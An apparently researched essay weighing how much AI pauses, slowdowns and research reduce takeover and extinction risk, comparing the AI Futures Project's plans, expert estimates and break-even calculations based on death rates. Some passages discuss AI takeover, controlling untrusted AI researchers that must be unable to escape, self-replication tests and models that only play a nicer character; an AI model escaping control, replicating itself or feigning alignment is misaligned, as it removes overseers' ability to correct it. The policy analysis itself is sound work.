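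The right rule depends on why alignment is hard. Halving the risk makes sense if there are many separate ways to fail and each year of research removes some of them. Adding percentage points makes sense over a limited range if there is a fixed chance, say 25%, that ten years of work produces a solution that people would otherwise lack. Even then, that chance helps only in worlds that would otherwise fail. Someone who expects a 96% chance of survival could gain at most 4 points, and would gain only 1 from a 25% chance of fixing whatever would have gone wrong.

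In the second person's figures, the risk falls by almost half, from 99% to 50%, although this person described the change as an improvement of about 5,000%. The figures were not an estimate of what ten years would achieve. This person reported that mathematicians tended to think the problem was impossible or would take hundreds of years. The first person thought that current models' ability to follow instructions offered a much quicker route.

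Both admitted they knew little. The first said it would be a mistake to trust anyone's estimate, because people of roughly equal expertise, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, give very different odds. The second thought a pause should last until researchers had met specific technical requirements, since nobody could promise that ten years would be enough. Nobody would then have to guess the length in advance, but it would be impossible to predict what would be lost by pausing.

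### What comes with the ten years in AI 2040

In Plan A, the AI Futures Project recommends much more than ten extra years before superintelligence. In the scenario, as Hamamoto summarises it, the US and China spend 2029 locating the world's AI chips and halting new training runs, while companies keep running the models they already have. Development resumes in 2030 under four principles:

- Governments slow down whenever they need to in order to be confident about safety.
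- Companies publish almost all of their AI research, so that rivals and outside auditors can spot dangerous methods or hidden loyalties.
- Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.
- Progress comes mainly from larger data centres instead of better algorithms, because governments can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm that has leaked.

As Astral Codex Ten describes it, the halt at top-expert level, which begins in 2035, gives billions of AI systems time to work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres. AI systems from other companies and countries watch them, and people review anything suspicious. The systems working on alignment don't have to be fully trustworthy at the start, but the plan relies on their being unable to escape and on their doing enough honest work to build successors that people can trust more.

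Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, compared this plan with the alternatives, assuming that somebody attempts each one from early 2029. Plan B is to sabotage China's AI programme and use the larger lead for safety. Plan C+ relies on US regulation, Plan C relies on the leading company giving up some of its lead, and Plan D is a race at nearly full speed. Hamamoto reports the chance of avoiding takeover under each plan, and the table shows the corresponding risk of takeover. The last column is calculated from Lifland's figures, assuming that no future with a takeover counts as great.

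| Plan | Length of takeoff | Risk of takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance of a great future if there is no takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 28% | 42% | 58% |
| B: sabotage | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 56% |
| C: company spends its lead | About 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 75% | 10% | 40% |

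Takeoff here means the period from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over. Six years is Lifland's median across the different ways Plan A might go, so it doesn't have to match the ten-year delay in the story.

In Lifland's estimates, replacing the race with Plan A lowers the risk of takeover by 47 points. As with Greenblatt's plans, time alone doesn't seem to explain the reduction. Takeoff differs by only about five weeks between Plans C and D, yet Lifland puts the risk 15 points lower under Plan C. Most of that difference must come from how the developers behave. Plan D covers projects that devote as little as 1% of their resources to safety, whereas in the Plan C story companies tell the president that they can devote 20% of their computing power to it. Moving from Plan C to Plan A adds almost five years of takeoff and removes another 32 points. If that reduction is due entirely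 to time, the rate of safety progress is about 14% a year. The rate is lower if transparency and better oversight account for some of the reduction.

Moving from Plan D to Plan A increases the amount of safety work much more than the time available. Lifland expects safety work to rise from about 200 researcher-years to a million, a 5,000-fold increase, and computing power for safety to rise 200,000-fold. If only researcher-years mattered, each doubling would cut the risk by about 8%, which is within the 6–10% that the argument for a two-year pause requires. This match is some evidence that the two estimates rest on roughly similar assumptions about how much research reduces risk, but Greenblatt worked on both, and a researcher-year is hard to define when AI does most of the research. Astral Codex Ten refers to tens of billions of researcher-years, presumably because it counts AI systems as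 researchers.

Greenblatt has also said that Plan A would still be useful if governments carried it out only partly or badly, because having verification and very strong transparency "suffices to go pretty far" (quoted in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*). If Greenblatt is right, some of the 47 points would not require the full ten years.

### How far the authors of AI 2040 agree

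Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. The individual authors' estimates differ much more under Plans C and D than under Plan A. According to Hamamoto, they put the risk of takeover under Plan A at 19% to 30%. Under Plan C, Greenblatt estimates about 20%, Brendan Halstead about a third, Lifland and Romeo Dean about half, and Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo roughly 70%. Under Plan D, the estimates range from 45% for Greenblatt to 90% for Kokotajlo.

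They mostly agree on the risk that would remain with a careful ten-year delay, but disagree sharply on the risk without one. Kokotajlo must think replacing Plan D with Plan A removes at least 60 percentage points of risk, since even the highest estimate for Plan A is 30%. For Greenblatt, the same change removes at most 26 points. Two people who helped write the same plan therefore differ more than twofold on how much risk it would remove, and the difference would be even larger for someone who expects Plan C instead of a race.

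The 2026 estimates for Plan A also look worse than Greenblatt's figure of 7% from the year before. The authors' lowest published estimate in 2026 was almost three times as high. Both plans involve strong international cooperation and about ten years of delay, but they are not identical, and the 2026 estimates may allow for more ways of carrying the plan out badly. The authors concede in their list of questions and answers that "significant existential risk" would remain even with good implementation.

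### Comparing the delay with solved alignment

Lifland's figures allow a comparison between the ten-year delay and solved alignment. A complete alignment solution found during Plan D's race would cut the risk of takeover from 75% to zero. If the worlds it saved turned out as well as those that would have avoided takeover anyway, the chance of a great future would be 40%. That chance is 42% under Plan A, which includes the ten-year delay but doesn't guarantee that alignment is solved.

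The two outcomes are almost equal because Plan A both makes takeovers less likely and improves the odds of a great future if no takeover happens. Compared with the race, it raises the chance of a great future by 32 percentage points. About 19 of those points come from fewer takeovers and the other 13 from the improved odds without one, presumably because power is less concentrated and people have longer to decide what they want. Completely solving alignment reduces the chance of a takeover by much more, but it doesn't improve the odds of a great future once a takeover has been avoided.

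This result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. If the chance of a great future under Plan D were 15% instead of 10%, solving alignment would raise it to 60%, well above Plan A. Lifland would surely not insist on a difference of 5 percentage points. A future can also fall short of great without being an existential catastrophe, so this comparison favours delay more than a comparison of existential risk alone might. Solving alignment clearly reduces takeover risk more, by all 75 percentage points compared with 47 under Plan A.

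### Why the ten years might achieve less

The estimates for Plan A depend on AI systems doing useful alignment research while people keep them under control. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that people would still have any choice about handing over power after ten years with millions of human-level AI systems. The project's reply divided this into two questions, whether people can safely control AI up to the level of top experts if companies have to make a solid case for safety, and whether they will then solve alignment adequately within a couple of years of reaching that level. Governments would have to stop at a lower level of capability if control fails earlier, and extend the pause if alignment takes longer.

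In remarks that thezvi quotes, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future so far but doubts it would work as written, because people working with AI systems on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. If so, a million researcher-years could increase confidence in those answers without reducing the risk. Soares thinks the main hope for the plan is that it might produce evidence alarming enough to persuade governments to shut down AI development altogether.

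The authors are sympathetic to a shutdown and think it might even be better than Plan A. Lifland's table has no figures for a shutdown, though they would come closest to showing how much risk extra time alone removes. One commenter in the same discussion argued that a deal helps much less if AI capabilities barely advance during it or if people don't use AI heavily for useful work. A supporter of dismantling the chip supply chain answered that the world might become more democratic, stable and peaceful over a hundred years, and so handle AI better. The two are describing different benefits of delay. More alignment research lowers the risk of takeover, while better institutions would also lower the risk from misuse and concentrated power.

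Another commenter put the chance of extinction or loss of human control at 98% if leading labs continue in anything like their present way. This commenter thought that regulating research while allowing it to continue would barely reduce the risk, and valued delay mainly because it gave humanity more time to be rescued by something unforeseen. At such high risk, almost any policy that worked would be worth having, but on this commenter's view Plan A probably wouldn't work. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, by contrast, found the whole scenario implausible because superintelligence need not mean near-omnipotence. He presumably thinks the starting risk is low, in which case a delay could remove little risk.

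## How the gain depends on when a pause starts and how long it lasts

Most estimates of what a pause would achieve assume that it comes late, once AI systems can do much of the safety research themselves. Some people think an earlier pause of the same length would be nearly worthless. Others think the world is more likely to manage an early pause than a late one.

### The case for waiting

Safety researchers can learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, and advanced models can also do some of the research. Partly for this reason, Astral Codex Ten objects to a simple six-month pause, which would give alignment researchers extra time but not when they could use it best.

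In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a question-and-answer session with Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, Wei Dai suggested several uses for an immediate pause, such as making AI better at philosophy. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, replied that a pause would plausibly help ten times as much with such problems if it came when AI could do a significant part of the work. He would choose an international pause in two years over one now. If the factor of ten is right and the benefit is proportional to length, a one-year pause at that later stage would help as much as a ten-year pause now. Davidson called the whole view very tentative and gave no calculation for the figure.

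Dai worries that AI will get better at impressing people than at philosophy, and thinks waiting might produce systems that greatly speed up coding and persuasion but do little for philosophy, or even set it back. Davidson expects AI to speed up philosophy less than coding but more than experimental science, since philosophers don't have to wait for laboratory results. The case for waiting seems stronger for alignment, because researchers can test at least some of that work by experiment.

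One forum writer argues, without much confidence, that mildly or moderately superhuman AI is the most dangerous. The writer thinks that AI about as clever as people would struggle to build an independent power base, and that researchers will have had a lot of practice at aligning AI by the time it is vastly superhuman. On this view, AI between these two stages might automate capabilities research much faster than safety research, so a pause just before AI becomes mildly superhuman would be especially valuable.

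Even in a late pause, somebody has to decide which AI systems should do the research. Another forum writer illustrates the choice with three generations of AI, each faster and more dangerous than the last. The first three columns of the table give the writer's figures, and the last two are calculations of what it would take to do the research that humans would normally do in 40 years.

| AI used during the pause | Speed-up of research | Existential risk per year | Time needed | Total risk |
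|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 10 times | 0.2% | 4 years | 0.8% |
| Middle | 20 times | 1% | 2 years | 2% |
| Strongest | 40 times | 5% | 1 year | 5% |

Doing the same research with the strongest AI system carries about six times as much risk as doing it with the weakest. So a longer pause can be useful even when AI is doing nearly all the work, because it gives people time to use slower, safer systems. The writer cares more about management, which might change the speed of safety research more than tenfold. He or she would prefer one year with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research in charge to three years under an average AI lab leader.

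### Whether research stalls without better models

Nora Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), argued that alignment research during a pause would resemble the research done before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran toy experiments. Belrose thinks this achieved very little and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. In Belrose's view, a pause would bring another "winter", in which researchers would accept plausible mistakes because they lacked the evidence to disprove them.

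Belrose contrasts those years with the success of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. That method made language models both better behaved and more useful. If alignment and capability are so closely linked, researchers may be unable to advance one while holding back the other.

The years before 2020 are weak evidence about a serious pause, because so few people were working on alignment. One supporter of a pause points out that theoretical alignment has received almost no effort in relative terms. If theorists got stuck during a pause, governments could end it and let capability grow slowly. Another critic notes that the early theorists' failure doesn't show that newer methods work. They had said that alignment was extremely hard, so their failure is roughly what one would expect if they were right. Training a model to be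 polite may only have taught it to play a nicer character.

Some theorists also deny that their field has stalled. In *Can you flesh out your view of how the community is making “slow but steady progress”*, a 2023 exchange, one reported a strong sense of making progress every year but admitted that this might not convince a sceptic. This sense of progress probably shouldn't convince a sceptic, since people pursuing a mistaken theory can feel it too.

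Belrose's objection had more force in 2023, when the proposal was to stop at about the level of GPT-4. Davidson agrees that a pause shortly after GPT-4's release would have achieved almost nothing. By 2026 AI systems were solving open mathematical problems. A pause at that level would leave researchers with powerful models to study and work with, so the years before GPT-3 are a poor guide to it. The gain from pausing now depends on how much more researchers could learn from the next generation or two of models.

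Better timing wouldn't change Belrose's mind about a pause. In the discussion after the essay, Belrose put the existential risk from a technical failure of alignment at 1–2%, and the chance of tyranny at roughly 30–40% if efforts to enforce a global pause succeeded. On those figures, even a pause that removed all the risk from misalignment would do far more harm than good.

### Conditional pauses

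A conditional pause begins when AI reaches an agreed level of danger, so nobody has to choose a date. In one example from the 2023 debate, regulators would test whether a model can copy itself and survive without human help. Developers would have to stop if the model could complete, say, 80% of the necessary steps with 80% reliability. They could continue only after showing that the danger wouldn't arise.

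This has several advantages over an immediate halt. Researchers get stronger models to study, and clearer evidence of danger might persuade governments to pause for longer. Agreement should also be easier to reach, because developers don't have to give up anything they are already doing and most people accept that nobody should build a very dangerous AI.

The threshold for a conditional pause is hard to choose. *We're not ready* (2023) warns that developers can make a model more capable after its main training, so a model that is safe when regulators test it might become dangerous later. If thieves have copied it by then, nobody can take it back. Regulators could allow for this by setting the threshold well below the dangerous level, but existing models have already crossed any threshold that is cautious enough, so the pause would start immediately.

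The threshold also has to allow for the time it takes to arrange a halt. If takeoff lasts four months and governments need a year to agree, they must start eight months before takeoff to stop even by the end of it. Katja Grace argues more generally in *AI pause: the case for ASAP* (2026) that nobody can stop AI at the exact moment they decide to, and that AI continues to become more dangerous while they try.

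A commenter replied that the US government's restrictions on Anthropic's Fable model showed how quickly it could act, and that it might mostly achieve a domestic pause by telling the big labs to stop and settling the details later. The commenter expected it to take longer to bring China on board. The point about the US is fair, though restricting a model's release doesn't stop the company from developing the next one.

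### Whether an early pause uses up support for a later one

Davidson has usually thought that people have "limited chips" for pausing and should save them until a pause would help most. The researcher Carl Shulman has similarly argued that a voluntary pause now could give up the chance of a more important one later, though he was more favourable to a binding agreement among the great powers.

Grace doubts that people have a fixed amount of willingness to pause. An early pause would build the machinery for a later one. The public feels powerless, and an early pause would show them that governments can control the technology. Attempting a pause for the first time when it matters most would also be risky.

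A commenter on that essay distinguished between pausing alone and pausing together. A company or country that pauses alone is limited by its lead over its rivals, so each month it pauses now leaves one less month to pause later. An international pause has no such limit, and the commenter knew of nobody who thought one was feasible but could last only a few months. The argument for saving pause time for later is therefore good for a company with a six-month lead but much weaker for governments negotiating a treaty.

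It is unclear whether a first pause would make a second one more likely. Commenters discussed the response to COVID-19, which taught governments how to develop vaccines quickly but may also have left people less willing to accept restrictions. One gave about a 50% chance that an early AI pause would make a later one more likely. Another feared that a regulator set up to prevent accidents would never allow development to restart, as they believed had happened with nuclear power.

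In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) argues that waiting makes even the first pause harder to achieve. Human-level AI would be worth so much money that companies would lobby hard to continue. If one person with a good model could do research that used to require a team, inspectors would find it harder to catch people working in secret. Society might also change so much that earlier plans would no longer work. Dickens admits that job losses could turn the public against AI strongly enough to outweigh these obstacles.

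If a late pause is ten times as useful as an early one, the factor Davidson gives, it remains the better aim unless it is less than roughly a tenth as likely. Dickens gives reasons to think a late pause would be harder to achieve, but they don't obviously make it that unlikely. The choice may matter less to campaigners than it seems, because Davidson supports efforts that bring any pause closer. Dickens also notes that by the time governments are ready to pause "as soon as possible", AI may already have reached human level.

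### A halt or a slowdown

With a slowdown, people don't have to pick the right moment to stop. One proposal from 2026 would slow AI so that the amount of progress made in 2025 would take five to ten years. The slowdown would start as soon as possible and last until superintelligence. Researchers would keep getting slightly better models to study, which partly answers Belrose's objection.

The delay from this slowdown depends on how far away superintelligence is. If it is two years away at the 2025 pace of progress, the slowdown would stretch those two years to between 10 and 20, a delay of 8 to 18 years. If it is only six months away, the delay would be 2 to 4½ years. A slowdown therefore delays superintelligence least when it is closest. But it could greatly lengthen a fast takeoff, since a year that would otherwise contain five years of progress at the 2025 pace would take 25 to 50 years.

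Davidson leans towards a slowdown over a halt if the total delay is the same, because a slowdown lets developers fix alignment problems as they arise. Critics reply that the right speed is as hard to choose as the right moment to stop, and that developers would still have to know whether each new model was safe. A halt is simpler to put into law, and inspectors could probably verify it more easily than a slowdown to a fifth of the old pace. One critic would accept a slowdown only in steps, with a halt after each one until scientists properly understood the most powerful systems.

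Governments may find it easier to agree on gradual limits. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* (2026) uses the START nuclear treaties as a model because they phased in their limits instead of requiring the US and Russia to stop everything at once. The latest, New START, gave the two countries seven years to meet its limits. Superintelligence could arrive sooner, so an AI treaty would probably have to take effect much faster.

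Institutions would have more time in a slowdown than in a race, but they might still have to cope with enormous change. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, say that change during the ten-year delay in *AI 2040* is faster than in any period in human history, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

### Why short delays may be worth most

MacAskill, in the exchange with Dai about problems other than takeover, argued that the first few months of extra time are the most valuable. He was considering a takeoff in which AI rapidly improves its own software, and suggested that the value of lengthening it grows no faster than the logarithm of its length. With a logarithm, each doubling adds the same amount:

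gain = k × log₂(new length ÷ old length)

Here k is the value of one doubling. Going from six months to a year is worth as much as going from ten years to twenty, although the second change adds twenty times as much time. MacAskill thinks the real curve probably flattens even faster, so the first doubling would be worth more than the later one.

If takeoff would otherwise last six months, adding two years makes it five times as long, or about 2.3 doublings. Adding ten years makes it 21 times as long, or 4.4 doublings, so a ten-year delay would be worth less than twice as much as a two-year delay. Nick Bostrom's advice to move quickly and then pause briefly also relies on extra time being most valuable near the end.

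MacAskill gives three main reasons. Research usually has diminishing returns. The benefit has an upper limit, because people can't do better than solve a problem completely. And even a short delay would keep people from being taken by surprise and help them get into a position to steer towards a good future.

The upper limit proves less than MacAskill suggests. It means the curve must flatten eventually, but the curve could get steeper for decades first. The argument also applies only to time added to takeoff. If governments halt AI for five years and takeoff then still lasts six months, this formula gives no value to the pause.

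Diminishing returns alone don't make six months as valuable as a decade. Dai offers this simple formula for the chance of success after a pause of x years:

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

If the chance of failure starts at 50% and halves every ten years, a rate of safety progress of about 7% a year, each year adds less to the chance of success than the one before. The second decade still adds 12.5 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the first six months. The two gains would be equal only if returns fell much more steeply, so that an extra month was worth a twentieth as much when takeoff is already ten years long as when it is six months long.

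### Why long delays may be worth more

Dai gave three reasons why returns might increase with time, at least for a while. One is Dickens's point that failing to solve any one of the post-alignment problems could ruin the future. If the problems are independent and each follows the formula above, the chance of solving all n of them is f(x)ⁿ. Dai compared one problem with four, and the table adds eight, the number on Dickens's list.

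| Length of pause | One problem | Four problems | Eight problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% | 10% |
| 20 years | 87.5% | 59% | 34% |
| 30 years | 93.8% | 77% | 60% |

With four problems, the first decade adds 25.4 percentage points, the second adds 27.0, and the third adds only 18.6. With eight problems, the third decade adds slightly more than the second.

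When there are more than two problems, the benefit of extra time rises at first, because progress on one problem is of little use while the others are likely to fail. If there are n problems and r is the chance of failing at each, the benefit of a little more time is proportional to r(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹, which is greatest when r = 1/n. With four problems, the peak comes when the chance of failure at each is 25%, which Dai's formula reaches at ten years. With eight problems the peak comes at twenty years, and with one or two, returns diminish from the start.

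The increase from the first decade to the second is small, and it depends on poor starting odds. If people already had a 90% chance of solving each of the four problems, returns would diminish from the start. They would also diminish if each problem accounted for a quarter of the future's value, because solving three would be worth three quarters as much as solving all four. If better institutions tended to solve all four problems together, the curve would look more like the one for a single problem. Dai's formula is only an example, so it shows that increasing returns are possible but not that they are likely.

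Dai's second reason is human enhancement, since each new group of enhanced people could speed up the work once they grew up. If this doubled the rate of progress after twenty years, the third decade would add 29.5 points instead of 18.6 in the case with four problems. But a ten-year pause would probably gain almost nothing from enhancement, because the children would still be growing up.

In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, Kokotajlo thought it almost impossible to raise the whole population's intelligence by three standard deviations within 30 years, and very unlikely even within 60. A few exceptionally able people might appear sooner, but they might use their abilities to build superintelligence faster. The commenter who wanted enhancement replied that most enhanced people would probably want to stop anyone doing this, and that a more intelligent world would have options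 nobody can think of today. That is plausible, but it makes enhancement an argument for a pause of many decades.

The third reason is that people might at some point understand the situation well enough to adopt a nearly optimal policy, such as pausing until the total risk from AI is acceptably low. The last bit of progress before that point would be extremely valuable, so a pause that ended just before it would miss most of the benefit.

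Nobody knows where such a threshold lies, though, and this uncertainty smooths out the curve. If the threshold is equally likely to come at any time in the next thirty years, every year of pause adds the same one-in-thirty chance of reaching it. MacAskill similarly doubted that small delays would achieve very little, given how uncertain people are about the difficulty of the problems. Dai replied that the case for a long pause doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. This seems right if some problems can't be brought to an acceptable level in less than several decades, but the shape still matters to anyone choosing how long a pause to aim for.

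### What happens if a long pause breaks down

These curves all assume that the pause holds, and none includes the rapid catch-up that better chips could allow once it ends. Belrose calculated that if chip performance for a given price keeps doubling every two and a half years, it will be 16 times as high after ten years and 256 times as high after twenty.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a similar objection to a long slowdown. As more companies and countries acquire enough chips and software to build superintelligence, a single secret project might manage it within a week. Each company or country would be tempted to go first for fear that another would. If the deal to slow down collapsed, the race would be faster and more dangerous than if there had been no deal. This is a serious drawback for anyone who expects takeoff to go fairly well by default. It matters little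 to someone who thinks AI is 99% likely to cause extinction anyway, because a faster race could hardly make matters worse.

A small chance of collapse is enough to cancel the increasing returns in Dai's example. Suppose a pause has a 3% chance of collapsing each year and every collapse ends in failure. With four problems, the overall chance of success is 23% for a planned pause of ten years, 32% for twenty and 31% for thirty. The second decade adds only about 9 points, and the third slightly lowers the chance of success. But not every collapse would be fatal, and a collapse might be less harmful if the pause had started early, because AI would still be further from a dangerous level.

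### Choosing between a short pause, a long pause and research

Suppose campaigners can aim for either a one-year pause or a ten-year pause. The next table shows how much more the ten-year pause would achieve under each curve, and how likely it must be, compared with the one-year pause, to be the better aim. The table assumes that both pauses hold, and its logarithmic case starts from a six-month takeoff.

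| How the gain grows | Gain from ten years compared with one | Relative chance at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of takeoff length | 2.8 times | 36% |
| Dai's formula, one problem | 7.5 times | 13% |
| Dai's formula, four problems | 13.7 times | 7% |

If campaigners had a 20% chance of winning a one-year pause, then under the logarithm they should prefer campaigning for a ten-year pause only if that had more than about a 7% chance of success. With four problems, the threshold would be 1.5%. The required chance therefore differs about fivefold between the two curves, even if everyone agrees on how politically difficult each pause would be.

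The value of extra research, measured in time, also depends on how long takeoff lasts. If progress depends on effort multiplied by time, doubling the effort has the same effect as doubling the time. Under the logarithmic model, doubling research is equivalent to adding six months to a six-month takeoff, or ten years to a ten-year one. Someone who expects a very short takeoff should therefore be keen to gain a few months, while someone who expects a long one should usually prefer to fund more research.

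With four problems, a pause and research can make each other more valuable. Completely solving one problem, say alignment, raises the chance of overall success from 6% to 12.5% without a pause, and from 32% to 42% with a ten-year pause. The pause also adds more, about 30 percentage points instead of 25, because the time spent on the other three problems is less likely to be wasted.

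## What a year of delay or a research budget must achieve to be worth its cost

Delay or research can lower existential risk by too little to justify its downsides. For delay, the usual test is a break-even rate, the smallest fall in risk that makes up for waiting one more year. This rate depends on whose interests count. It is usually between a third of a percentage point and one percentage point if only people who already exist count (a person-affecting view), but it could be less than a millionth of a percentage point if everyone who might exist in the future also counts (an impersonal view).

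### What a year costs people alive now

Superintelligence might cure most diseases, and perhaps ageing. If so, delaying it by a year would mean the deaths of many people it would have saved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects that AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, and mentions losing a father to an illness that became curable a few years later. He accepts that delay has this downside but still wants to slow down, because he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

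The most common figure for what a one-year pause must achieve comes from a forum exchange, apparently in the comments on Tabarrok (2024), *AI Regulation is Unsafe*. One commenter, apparently Matthew Barnett, used the world's death rate before COVID-19, about 0.7% a year, as the threshold. The other, apparently Daniel Kokotajlo, agreed that this was the right threshold for people who mostly care about those alive today. He thought a one-year pause at about the time AI matches human abilities would easily exceed it, improving the chance of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points. The first commenter put the total risk at not much more than 10%, so a gain that large would have to eliminate nearly all of it.

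Kokotajlo apparently guessed that one year would give roughly half the benefit of ten. This matters a lot because the test applies to each extra year separately. If the first year lowers risk by 10 percentage points, the other nine lower it by another 10, or about 1.1 points each, and every year passes the test. If the gains are only a third as large, the first year still passes easily, but the other nine lower risk by less than 0.4 points each and fail.

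The 0.7% figure is slightly too strict, because AI would have killed some of the people who die while waiting. Let m be the share of people who die in a year and whom superintelligence would have saved. Let r be the risk of launching now, and r′ the risk of launching a year later. Someone alive today reaches a safe future with probability 1 − r if nobody waits and (1 − m)(1 − r′) if everybody does. The two are equal when:

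r − r′ = m × (1 − r′)

| Risk of everyone dying if AI is launched now | Fall needed to repay one year, with m = 0.7% | As a share of the starting risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.69 points | 35% |
| 4% | 0.68 points | 17% |
| 10% | 0.63 points | 6% |
| 30% | 0.49 points | 1.6% |
| 50% | 0.35 points | 0.7% |

The required fall in risk is about the same in percentage points whatever the starting risk, but as a share of that risk it varies fiftyfold. Greenblatt's and Lifland's figures for their longest delays imply a relative cut of at most 10–14% a year. That is enough for someone who starts with a 10% estimate of the risk, but too little for someone who starts with 4%.

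### A takeover that some people survive

The table assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone. The commenter who is apparently Greenblatt expects about half of people to survive a takeover but allows for some of them being treated badly, and so counts it as equivalent to three fifths of people dying. A year of delay counts as equivalent to 0.5% of people dying. The break-even fall in takeover risk is then:

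0.5% ÷ 60% = 0.83 percentage points

The commenter's answer is a reduction of about 1/40. This is a relative cut, since the break-even reduction of 0.83 percentage points is 1/36 of the commenter's 30% takeover risk, close enough to 1/40 for a rough estimate. If 1/40 meant 2.5 percentage points instead, the reduction would save the equivalent of 1.5% of people, three times the loss from a year of delay and so far above break-even.

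By this standard, the benefit of the two-year pause the commenter favours far outweighs its harm. The pause would reduce takeover risk by 10–15 percentage points, which is equivalent to saving 6–9% of people, and the harm from delay would be equivalent to losing 1%. The pause would still be worthwhile if the estimate of its benefit were five times too high.

### How firm the cost of a year is

The death rate is rising as the world's population ages. In another exchange, Barnett used an average of 68 million deaths a year over the coming decade, or about 0.83% of people alive today. A ten-year pause would then mean 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of the population. Barnett was answering a critic who had once used a 2% risk of AI catastrophe as a deliberately cautious figure. Halving that risk would cut it by only one percentage point, so even a two-year pause that did so would fail the test. The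 critic conceded that a pause wouldn't be worthwhile if future lives counted for nothing and it cut the risk by less than about one point a year, but expected a considerably larger cut.

Both sides of that exchange optimistically assume that superintelligence would immediately prevent nearly all deaths. Even a superintelligence might need human trials to test a cure, and trials take time. If it only halved the death rate, waiting would cause half as many deaths. Waiting would also cause fewer deaths if the pause let scientists keep using existing AI for medicine.

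Age also matters. American men of 25 have about a 4.3% chance of dying before they turn 45, or roughly 0.2% a year, so a purely selfish 25-year-old should accept a year's delay for a much smaller reduction in risk than an elderly person would. The critic, who was about that age, made this point, and Barnett asked whether the critic had any elderly relatives to care about.

Whether an old person's death should count as much as a young person's depends on how long superintelligence would let them live. Nick Bostrom wrote in a 2003 paper that extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. If the people who die during a delay would otherwise have lived another ten years (an invented figure), each loses a quarter as much, and the risk reduction needed to justify the delay falls from 0.7 points to less than 0.2. If superintelligence would let everyone live for thousands of years,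 old and young people lose almost the same amount, and the reduction needed is again 0.7 points.

One commenter also objected on moral grounds to counting these deaths the same as deaths caused by AI. The commenter compared delaying a cure to retiring a year before discovering it, which harms nobody, and compared building dangerous AI to running a factory that gives people cancer. Someone replied that a government enforcing a pause is more like a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. People who find the commenter's comparisons more convincing will accept a delay that reduces risk by less than the break-even rate.

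Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies this rule to the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. It finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would keep using a slightly older model in the meantime. If a year of delay must cut the risk by 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile, this delay must cut it by 0.24 points. Anthropic has already committed to a 14-day wait, which would delay superintelligence by 37 days if every company adopted it, and would need to cut the risk by 0.07 points. Both delays are much shorter than Amodei's extra year or two.

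### A verdict with a 6% margin

After reading a book that argues for a halt to AI, one forum writer used their own estimates to check whether a pause made sense. They assumed 60 million deaths a year, a world population of 8 billion, 40 years until advanced AI, and a ten-year pause that would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%.

| | No pause | Ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths before advanced AI | 2.4 billion | 3.0 billion |
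| Expected deaths from AI | 0.8 billion | 0.4 billion |
| Total | 3.2 billion | 3.4 billion |

By this estimate, the pause leads to 200 million more deaths, about 6% of the total, and the writer ended up very weakly against it. A commenter objected that small errors in the inputs could easily reverse such a close result. The writer agreed and said the exercise had mainly shown how uncertain the answer was.

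The 6% figure understates the difference between the two policies, because both totals include the 2.4 billion deaths in the first 40 years. The pause itself adds 600 million deaths and prevents 400 million. It lowers the risk by half a percentage point a year and would need to lower it by three quarters of a point to break even. That gap is still small for guesses of this kind. The two policies would be equal if superintelligence prevented only two thirds of deaths, or if the starting risk were 15% and the pause still halved it. One person in the discussion put the starting risk at 60%.

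Counting deaths also ignores the extra years that people live during a pause. If AI were certain to kill everyone, a ten-year pause would let 8 billion people live another decade, but the calculation would record only 600 million extra deaths. The writer at first accepted this result, but later said it was partly a confusion left over from a version with a growing population. With a 10% risk, the extra decade is worth about one expected year of life per person, which the table leaves out.

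The writer gave future people almost no weight. Another commenter noted that if a trillion people might live after advanced AI arrives, cutting extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points would save a billion of them, more than any number in the table except the totals and the deaths before AI.

### Counting everyone who might ever live

Bostrom's 2003 paper contains the best-known version of that argument. He calculated that every second of delay in colonising our local supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of a few years or decades loses a tiny fraction of what people could eventually achieve, whereas an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. He concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

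If the future lasts a billion years and each year is worth the same, one year of delay loses a billionth of the future's value. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point gains a hundredth of that value, or the equivalent of 10 million years. A year of delay therefore breaks even if it reduces risk by one ten-millionth of a percentage point, about seven million times less than the 0.7-point threshold for people alive now.

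Modest changes in assumptions can raise that rate sharply. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year until superintelligence arrives. Waiting a year then adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk, a million times Bostrom's figure. Discounting has a similar effect. If a good outcome loses 1% of its value for every year it is postponed, each year of delay has to reduce risk by up to one percentage point.

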